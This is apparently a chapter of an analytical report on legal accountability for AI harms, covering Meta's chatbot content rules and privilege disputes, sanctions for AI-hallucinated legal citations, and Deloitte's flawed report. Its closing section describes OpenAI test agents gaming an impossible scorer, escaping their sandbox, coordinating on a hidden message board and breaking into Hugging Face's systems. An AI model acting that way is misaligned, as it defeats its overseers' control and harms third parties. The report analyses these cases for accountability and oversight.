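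### What the rules allowed

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to judge which answers were acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. According to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise a child's looks, even an eight-year-old's. It barred chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that it also banned describing sexual actions to a child during role play.

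The rules also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could write a false story about a living person's health if it added that the story was untrue. But it could not give definitive medical, legal or financial advice with words such as "I recommend".

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. Reuters did not report what the lawyers had advised about the passages on children. The reviewers seem to have recognised familiar legal risks, such as unqualified medical advice, but to have had no familiar rule about chatbots that flirt. Because several departments approved the document, each may also have assumed that another had considered whether it was safe for children.

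After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and admitted that enforcement had been uneven. But three departments had approved these passages. If the passages contradicted company policy, either the departments did not read them closely or the policy was less clear than Stone suggested.

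Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to release the new rules, so outsiders cannot check them. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025) reports that Meta soon added restrictions for teenagers, blocking chatbot conversations with them about self-harm and romance.

### What a lawyer who objected could have done

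Each American state makes its own rules for lawyers, mostly following the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Suppose an in-house lawyer had read the passage about children and thought it dangerous. Under the Model Rules, the lawyer's duties and options go in roughly this order:

1. Advise against it. The client is the company, not its executives or the children who use its products. The lawyer owes the company candid advice, which can include moral objections as well as legal ones.
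2. Refuse to help with a crime or fraud. The lawyer may explain the legal consequences of a plan but may not assist conduct that the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent, and must resign from the work if continuing would break this rule. A plan that is merely unwise, or likely to attract lawsuits, falls outside the ban.
3. Report up. A lawyer who knows that someone in the company is breaking the law, in a way likely to injure the company substantially, must normally tell more senior people, if necessary the board.
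4. Tell outsiders, in rare cases. The duty of confidentiality covers everything the lawyer learns in representing the client. The lawyer may break it to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, but does not have to. There are narrower exceptions for some financial frauds and for clear violations of the law that the board refuses to stop.

An official comment on the last rule gives the example of a client that accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may warn the authorities if there is a substantial risk that someone who drinks the water will become seriously ill, even if the lawyer cannot tell who it will be. A chatbot that encourages self-harm in a small fraction of millions of conversations might fit that example. One that flirts with teenagers fits it less easily, because the harm is real but seldom physical.

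California, where Meta has its headquarters, gives lawyers less freedom to speak. They may disclose a client's confidences only to prevent a *criminal* act likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm, and must normally try to talk the client out of it first. Releasing a badly designed chatbot is usually not a crime. A Californian lawyer who objected to Meta's rules could therefore have argued against them, gone to the board or resigned, but almost certainly could not have told parents about them.

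### The research on young users

In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that four current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about the company's studies of children's safety, mostly in virtual reality. They said that Meta's lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes veto such research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. According to the documents, Meta advised researchers to involve lawyers in sensitive work so that legal privilege would protect it, and to avoid words such as "illegal" in their findings.

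Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee the next day. Sattizahn had told the Post that his manager made him delete a recording in which a teenager in Germany said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Meta replied that privacy laws require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It called the wider story a false narrative based on a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022.

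Privacy law may have required the deletion, but researchers could have written an anonymous note of what the boy said. The approval of 180 studies does not disprove the accusation that lawyers changed some of them or stopped other studies.

### What privilege covers

Legal privilege is narrower than the duty of confidentiality, and the company has to show that it applies. This is roughly how American courts would treat documents about a study of chatbots and teenagers:

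| Document | Can an opponent get it? |
|---|---|
| Survey data showing that chatbots flirt with 13-year-olds | Yes, because privilege protects communications and not the facts in them |
| A researcher's request for legal advice about the data | No |
| The lawyer's reply | No, unless the client used the advice for a crime or fraud |
| A research report with a lawyer copied in | Usually yes |
| Tests that lawyers ordered so that they could give legal advice | Often no, as with Workday's bias tests |
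| A lawyer's opinion on whether teenagers will like a feature | Yes, because it is business advice |

Labeling a document as legal does not make it privileged. In a copyright case against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the company's privilege claim over log entries by an employee who was not a lawyer. He had changed an item's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW", but was only carrying out a business compliance policy.

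### Three courts and the same four documents

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law, over harm to teenagers who use its platforms. Meta handed over four documents during the case and then tried to take them back as privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams refused on 23 October 2025. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes the documents, in which Meta's researchers passed on what its lawyers had told them in 2022 and 2023:

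- In two of them, lawyers advised removing parts of research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts.
- Another was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.
- The last concerned legal advice on a presentation about teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which the researchers had planned to give to Meta's executives.

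Williams did not accept all of the District's arguments. A Meta executive had publicly denied in 2021 that the company buried research it disliked. Williams held, much as Beeler did in the Workday case, that a company does not give up privilege over legal advice by making a general public statement on the same subject.

Williams relied instead on the *crime-fraud exception*, under which privilege does not protect advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. She read it to include other misconduct incompatible with fair litigation. Related lawsuits against Meta were already under way when the lawyers gave their advice, and she found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed that advice to obscure its liability. Probable cause is a low standard, and she stressed that she had not decided whether Meta committed any misconduct. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block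 internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quotes Meta's denial that any research findings had been "deleted or destroyed".

In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in how it now described the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). Within ten days, a federal court and a state court in California had examined the same four documents and reached the opposite conclusion.

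*Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta by two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, gives the two courts' reasons. The federal court considered sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to do, and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. The state court held that lawyers may advise a client on the direction of its future research, how to describe the findings and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Opponents may still use the research itself in court.

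The California courts seem closer to the right limit on privilege. As the Chamber and NetChoice point out, lawyers routinely tell employees not to present one person's guess as the company's conclusion and not to write "this is negligence" in their notes. If making a company harder to sue counted as misconduct, that advice would lose its protection too, and employees would stop asking for it.

But the Californian test does little about studies that lawyers block. If a lawyer has a finding removed, a court can compare the two versions, but a blocked study leaves nothing to compare. The teenagers, their parents and Meta's own executives never learn what it would have found. A legal duty to carry out particular safety studies would address this problem better than a wider crime-fraud exception.

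The D.C. Court of Appeals left Williams's orders in place in July 2026, without holding that she was right. To win its petition, Meta had to show that the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

### What the trials added

In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction (McGregor, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, 2026). In August four states took Meta to trial in Oakland over harm to children, and Meta settled within ten days. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion and covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. A separate agreement with Texas is worth more than $1 billion. About $5 billion of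 the $17.1 billion depends on rival platforms accepting similar obligations.

Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Because the District joined the settlement, its own case will probably never determine whether Meta's lawyers helped the company mislead anyone. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that an independent auditor will be able to read Meta's internal documents and take concerns directly to a committee of state attorneys general. However, the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see them.

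The litigation did reveal more about how Meta uses privilege. During the Oakland trial, the judge told one of Meta's in-house lawyers that they were "absolutely wrong" about the legal standard (Law360's *Meta Atty 'Absolutely Wrong' On Client Privilege, Judge Warns*). A federal judge later ordered Meta to reconsider its privilege claims for 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had alleged a "culture of privilege abuse", and their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation lawyers use to mark withheld documents (Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*). The joke on the hats suggests that employees saw the label often.

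### Why companies write too little down

Meta's lawyers may simply have been responding to a conflict that every AI developer faces. Michael Celone and five co-authors, including Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, describe it in "Architecting Candor" (September 2026; abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor*, 2026). After an incident, engineers have to work out the cause before they can fix it, but a written account of the cause is also the evidence a claimant needs to prove a defect or carelessness. Companies therefore produce too few such accounts, so engineers have less to learn from and boards lack the information they need to supervise the company.

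American evidence law makes the problem worse. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the original product was defective, but most courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the improvement. A company therefore takes less legal risk if it quietly changes its chatbot's rules than if it first records why the old rules were dangerous.

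This account has some support, though nobody can count the reports that companies decided not to write. McGregor observes that many firms collect bug reports and user complaints instead of anything called an "incident" or a "harm". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that AI will have the same problem as cyber insurance, where lawyers discourage written findings. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, predict that AI companies' top lawyers will try to "tone down the candor", and call this rational. They also mention the counterargument that a company will look better to a jury if it warned of dangers and worked to reduce them.

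Hospitals provide a test of that argument. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. They had no comparison group, so the programme may not have caused the whole drop, but it clearly did not lead to a surge in lawsuits. AI companies cannot assume the same result, because a hospital settles with one patient at a time, while one candid memo about a chatbot could help thousands of claimants.

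### The proposed remedy

Celone and his co-authors propose separating three kinds of work. Systems would automatically record the facts of an incident. Lawyers would direct a privileged investigation into its causes and the company's liability. A third channel would turn objective safety findings into engineering requirements. For a chatbot, the automatic record might include the model version, the user's estimated age and whether a filter intervened. The requirement might be to end romantic role play if the model estimates that the user is under 18, without assigning blame for the lack of such a rule.

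The company would also use its past incidents to set a *tripwire* in advance for sending a case to the lawyers. The tripwire might be a certain number of flagged conversations per million. Managers then couldn't call in the lawyers just because the early findings looked embarrassing.

The proposal only partly answers the objection that protected records hide wrongdoing. A lawyer cannot soften an automatic record, and claimants could still demand it. But much of the disputed research at Meta consisted of studies that people designed and wrote up, which automatic records would not replace. The company also chooses its own tripwire and could set it so low that every serious incident becomes privileged. Injured people would then have the logs without the explanation, and would need to pay an expert to work it out again.

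These weaknesses could be reduced if a regulator or outside auditor approved the tripwire, and if the company had to report any continuing danger that its privileged investigation found. The co-authors, however, recommend new laws to shield companies from liability or enforcement linked to reporting an incident. Such a law would be reasonable if it only stopped claimants from using the report itself in court, since they could still sue with other evidence. If it also protected the company from claims over the incident, a reckless developer could avoid liability by reporting what it had done.

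### Did protection raise reporting elsewhere?

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. In 1976 the American aviation regulator arranged for NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to collect reports of near misses. NASA removes the names, and pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days normally avoid a penalty. Crimes and accidents are excluded. By the late 2010s NASA was receiving around 100,000 reports a year, though air traffic had also grown and filing had become easier.

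Denmark offers better evidence because the change there was sudden. In 2001 it passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported, except for gross negligence. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the law to 980 in its first year. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the protection and how much from the duty. The European Union later included both in its aviation rules, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends as a model for reporting serious incidents under the AI Act.

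The example of medicine is less encouraging. Since 2005, American law has kept a hospital's safety analyses out of most lawsuits if the hospital prepares them for a recognised patient safety organisation, though the patient's medical record stays available. Yet in 2012 federal inspectors found that staff had not reported 86% of events that harmed hospital patients, partly because they did not realise that these counted as harm. Legal protection cannot get people to report a problem they have not recognised, and the same difficulty is likely with chatbots.

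The aviation schemes mainly protect the individual who reports, while Celone and his co-authors want to protect the company. After a crash, families can still sue the airline, and government investigators examine the wreckage regardless of what the airline has recorded. People harmed by a chatbot usually have no such investigators. If AI companies were given the protection without such investigators being created, the public would know less about chatbot harms than it does about aviation accidents.

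### Where a company can place its lawyers

A veto is the most reliable way for lawyers to stop an unlawful launch, but it also lets them stop research, as Meta's staff allege. Lawyers have more reason to refuse a study than to allow it, because they may have to defend its findings in court, whereas nobody will blame them for a danger the company never discovered.

Meta's chatbot rules went through *sign-off*, in which lawyers and other departments each approve a document. This brings in more expertise but makes it easy for each department to rely on the others to catch problems. It works better when each department has to answer a specific question in writing, such as whether the examples are safe for a 13-year-old. This slows the launch and puts pressure on whoever signs last.

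If lawyers only give advice, the executives who run the product remain clearly responsible for it. But the executives can ignore good advice, and the lawyer then has little choice but to take the matter to their superiors, which few employees will do often.

The last option is to *separate safety findings from litigation defence*. Researchers report to a senior safety executive, and lawyers may comment on their work but not edit or block it. The company will sometimes have to hand damaging documents to its opponents, and may lose cases it would otherwise have won. For a company of Meta's size, the separation seems worth these risks, and lawyers would keep a veto over plans that would break the law. A start-up with one lawyer cannot easily divide the work, but it can at least keep the original version of every safety study and a record of who asked for changes.

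## Lawyers who file false citations written by AI

Lawyers who research a case with a chatbot are deployers themselves, unlike Meta's lawyers, who were advising on chatbots that their client had built. Courts hold lawyers responsible for everything they file, whatever software produced it. The best-known failure is the *hallucinated* citation, where a language model makes up a plausible case name, reference and quotation for a judgment that does not exist. Anyone can look up most citations for free in a few minutes, so courts have had little sympathy for lawyers who did not check.

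### Mata v. Avianca: drafter, signer and firm

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wrote a reply based on research he did with ChatGPT. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. According to Judge Kevin Castel's order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), LoDuca checked the reply's style but read none of the cases it cited, several of which were fake.

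Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. Castel suggested that he would have seen the matter quite differently if Schwartz and LoDuca had owned up soon afterwards. Instead, when he ordered them to produce the cases, LoDuca got extra time by claiming to be on holiday, although Schwartz was the one going away. LoDuca then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts from the fake judgments attached. Schwartz had already searched for one of these judgments without finding it.

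Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith. He imposed a single $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, jointly and severally, and made them write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. The firm had to share the penalty because Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes firms jointly responsible for their lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

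OpenAI paid no penalty. Rule 11 allows a judge to punish lawyers, law firms and parties, and it requires a lawyer to make reasonable inquiries before signing a filing. A software company doesn't sign the filing, so it has no such duty to the court. Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, as long as a lawyer checks the result.

### Ayinde: how far up the duty goes

The English High Court took a similar view two years later, but paid more attention to the people in charge. *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025) dealt with two cases together. In one, Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, cited five cases that did not exist while representing a homeless man who was seeking temporary housing. When the council's lawyers pointed this out, the law centre that had hired her sent a reply she had drafted, which said the errors were easy to explain. A judge ordered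 Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

Forey denied knowingly using AI. The High Court thought she had either included fake citations deliberately or used AI and then lied about it. Either would be contempt of court, which requires more than carelessness. The court decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because the proceedings could not have dealt with possible failings by the people who trained and supervised her. It referred her and the law centre's solicitor, who had done too little after the council's warning, to their regulators.

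The court cleared the paralegal who had sent the reply. She had followed instructions throughout, but the first judge could not have known this because legal privilege still covered the emails that showed it. Privilege mainly helped the company in the Meta litigation, but here it had hidden evidence that helped the most junior person involved.

In the other case, a man claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank researched the law with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on the results. Of the 45 citations they put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error* reports that the court referred the solicitor to the regulator too.

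Lawyers in England must now check research done with AI against authoritative sources before using it, even if someone else did the research. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to ensure their lawyers comply, and the court said it would ask about those steps in future cases. It also said that public criticism alone would rarely be enough when a lawyer files false citations.

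### The professional duties

The American Bar Association first set out how existing professional rules apply to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. Four of the duties it covers matter most here:

- **Competence.** Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tool can and cannot do.
- **Checking.** They must verify its output. How thoroughly depends on the tool and the task, and the opinion sets no fixed standard.
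- **Supervision.** Managers must set clear policies on using AI and oversee those who use it.
- **Candour.** Lawyers may not knowingly make a false statement to a court, and must correct one they have made.

The opinion also covers confidentiality and fees. A lawyer who finishes a ten-hour task in one hour with AI cannot bill for ten.

Bar associations in at least 17 states and the District of Columbia have issued their own guidance, some of it before the national opinion, according to *Do Androids Dream of Billable Hours?* (2026), by Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen. West Virginia requires a client's written consent before a lawyer enters confidential information into a generative tool. California's 2026 guidance extends lawyers' duty of competence to their use of AI agents, which could send a bad filing to a court before a lawyer reads it. Leong therefore recommends that a person approve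 anything before an agent files or sends it.

Florida has gone further and changed its court rules to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for AI but decided against it. Such a rule adds little in principle, because a lawyer's signature already carries the same duty, but it may remind a busy lawyer to check the citations.

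### The sanctions of 2026

Schwartz said in 2023 that he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases. Few lawyers could plausibly say that by 2026. Judges have paid most attention to what lawyers did after someone noticed the error. Three of the cases below come from a review by the legal data company Vaquill (2026), and the fourth from Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026).

| Case | What happened after the error came to light | Sanction |
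|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | Lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them, which the judge called a cover-up | $110,204, the most in any American case involving a lawyer |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | The lawyer was not forthcoming | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | The lawyers asked to correct the brief without disclosing that they had used AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court; their firm must certify its filings for two years |
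| *Leiske v. Kidd*, Delaware, 2026 | The lawyer removed the quotation marks from made-up quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases | $2,500 for the lawyer and nothing for the firm |

Some lawyers kept citing fake cases even after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised the state's supreme court that it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

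A lawyer who files another lawyer's work can also avoid sanctions by being candid. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two but spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. LoDuca had been in a similar position until he misled the court.

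False citations can also harm a lawyer's client. A New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction for a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A client who loses a case this way may be able to sue the lawyer for negligence.

None of these courts punished a developer, even when the tool was sold to lawyers. In *Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product from the legal publisher that owns Westlaw. The court said that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". A lawyer could try to recover the loss from the vendor, but the contract would probably cap the vendor's liability, as AI vendors' contracts commonly do.

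Holding lawyers responsible for the false citations they file is mostly right. The lawyer knows which sentences are going to a judge and can look up every case, while the developer does not know whether a user is writing a brief or a novel. The lawyer is usually what Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can most easily prevent the harm.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. Charlotin includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was the cause, and makes no attempt to cover every fake citation. The total has grown about twentyfold in eighteen months:

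| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| January 2026 | About 700 |
| April 2026 | 1,352 |
| Late June 2026 | 1,633 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first figure dates from the time of a blog post by Willison (2025). The January and June figures come from freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing*, and the October figure comes from Vaquill. The latest comes from Robert's (2026) interview with Charlotin in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

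Most entries do not involve lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 American cases in which people represented themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents, of which 64% involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers. Professionals other than private lawyers make the same mistake. In November 2026 two High Court judges called a senior crown prosecutor's explanation for citing an invented case "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian understood that the case had come from an AI answer to an internet search. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a police officer who had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement meant to "make a judge or reader weep".

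The database also includes cases with no recorded punishment. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, and a monetary penalty in 158, with a median of $3,000.

### Are the errors becoming rarer?

The total can only rise, so the number of new cases is more informative. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models, but the latest figures will probably grow as he finds more decisions. Judges may also have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them.

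American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by 10 October 2026, a pace of about 465 a year. This increase does not prove that lawyers have become more careless. If they filed more than about 2.25 times as many AI-assisted documents in 2026 as in 2025, the risk per document fell. Use is rising. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But summer associates are students, and the survey did not count documents. Free citation-checking tools, such as those from Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, may also expose errors that courts would once have missed.

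*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, reports one known hallucination per 41,000 American cases. Clio got this figure by dividing the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 by the 955 or more that were then in the database. The figure is reassuring but not very useful, because the 40 million include an unknown number of cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only errors that someone caught. A better measure would come from checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each year and asking the lawyers whether they had used AI.

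The risk per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen during 2026, since new cases declined while AI use and checking both seem to have grown. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. An opponent can detect an invented case by searching for its name, but someone has to read a real case to detect a false account of it.

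### What better tools and firms' controls achieve

Specialised legal tools retrieve real documents before they write an answer, which should reduce fabrication. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and reported in 2025 that the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited did not support it, so most of these errors were not invented cases. The underlying models have improved a great deal since the tests, so the figures are probably too high for current products.

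Even a small error rate matters in a long brief. If each citation has a 1% chance of being wrong, a brief with 20 citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. If a person checks them all and catches 95% of the errors, the chance falls to about 1%.

There is much less evidence about firms' policies and training. Brinsa recounts that the firm in *Leiske* had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and that the lawyer responsible chaired its AI subcommittee. This one failure does not show how many others the policy prevented. Stanford CIS (2025) sorted 114 American cases by law firm and found that most of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms. Large firms' controls could explain this, but most American lawyers in private practice work in small firms anyway, which could also explain it. The court spared the firm in *Leiske*, which at least gave other firms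 a reason to adopt a policy. Requiring someone other than a filing's author to open every cited case would probably prevent more false citations than another training course.

### Nippon Life's attempt to make OpenAI pay

People who represent themselves have no licence to lose and often little money, so the threat of sanctions deters them less. The insurer Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has therefore sued ChatGPT's developer. Its opponent, Dela Torre, had settled a disability claim and agreed not to pursue it further. According to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*, she later uploaded her correspondence with her lawyers to ChatGPT and asked whether they were gaslighting her. It said they were, and she dismissed them and tried to reopen the case herself.

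Nippon alleges in its complaint that she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help, and then began a new lawsuit, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, encouraging her to break the settlement and helping her abuse the court process. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

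In May 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court in Chicago to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The court had not ruled when JetStream Security, a software vendor, reviewed the case.

Nippon has a grievance, because it had to pay lawyers to answer each filing and may never recover the cost from Dela Torre. OpenAI could also make ChatGPT more cautious about settled cases for every user at once. But licensing rules exist mainly to protect people from bad advice, and Dela Torre, not Nippon, took the advice. Dela Torre chose to file the motions, and a judge can restrict a litigant who files too many. A broad ruling against OpenAI might lead developers to make their chatbots refuse all legal questions, which would hurt people who cannot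 afford a lawyer. New York legislators have considered a narrower rule that would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue. Neither that bill nor a win for Nippon would relieve lawyers of their duty to check the citations they file.

### Deloitte's refund

Consultants who make the same mistake face far weaker rules than lawyers. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay Australia's employment department the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. Its report examined the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations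 had not changed.

Deloitte, the deployer, answered only to its client, under a contract. No judge questioned the people who wrote the report, and no regulator considered whether they should keep working as consultants. A lawyer's opponent has a strong reason to look for false citations, but nobody had the job of checking Deloitte's report, so the errors were found only because an outsider read it closely. The refund went to the department, although jobseekers would have borne the consequences if the errors had affected the report's advice.

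The problem continued at large consultancies after that episode. In June 2026, TechRadar described a KPMG report on AI that contained many hallucinations (Hale, 2026). Clients could copy the courts by requiring a named partner to certify that someone has read every source, and by withholding payment until they receive the certification.

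## OpenAI's test agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the agents and was the only organisation running them, so it was both developer and deployer, as Cruise was of its cars. Unlike Cruise's cars, which were already carrying passengers, the agents had no customers, and the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Much of the law described so far starts to apply when a company sells a system or uses it on the public, so it is poorly suited to harm caused by a test.

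### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI uses an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can hack. Agents try to break into target programs and prove that they succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data. OpenAI switches off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to see what the models could do without them. It runs the agents in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents still needed ordinary software packages, which they fetched from an internal server running Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. Flaws in Artifactory gave the agents a way out of the sandbox.

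In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the behaviour to May. It began in ordinary training tasks, some of which were impossible because they needed files the agents could not reach.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Probed the package server for a way to get the missing files, and began leaving notes on it for one another | OpenAI describes no response |
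| About 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the server | An internal team saw an agent using the notes as a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff on call traced it to the run and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Discovered the takeover, shut the server down, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and told JFrog of the flaw |
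| 7 July | Started new hacking tests | Allowed the tests to resume |

On 27 June the staff on call had an innocent explanation for what they saw, since hacking is expected in a hacking test. That explanation was much weaker by 5 July, because the agents had taken over a server that was not one of their targets. OpenAI still restarted the tests within two days. According to its report, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what it meant, although staff had identified it more than a week earlier. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

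### What the agents did

The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

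ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included some tasks that nobody could solve, and agents given those tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into anything. But in their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the data. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents tried to learn how the scorer worked, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

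The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, and on 10 July one of them found credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed publicly. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production units that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to one group of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read some private data. One agent drafted a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never took effect. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds up Hugging Face's daily totals and gets 17,613 actions by the agents before the company cut them off on 13 July.

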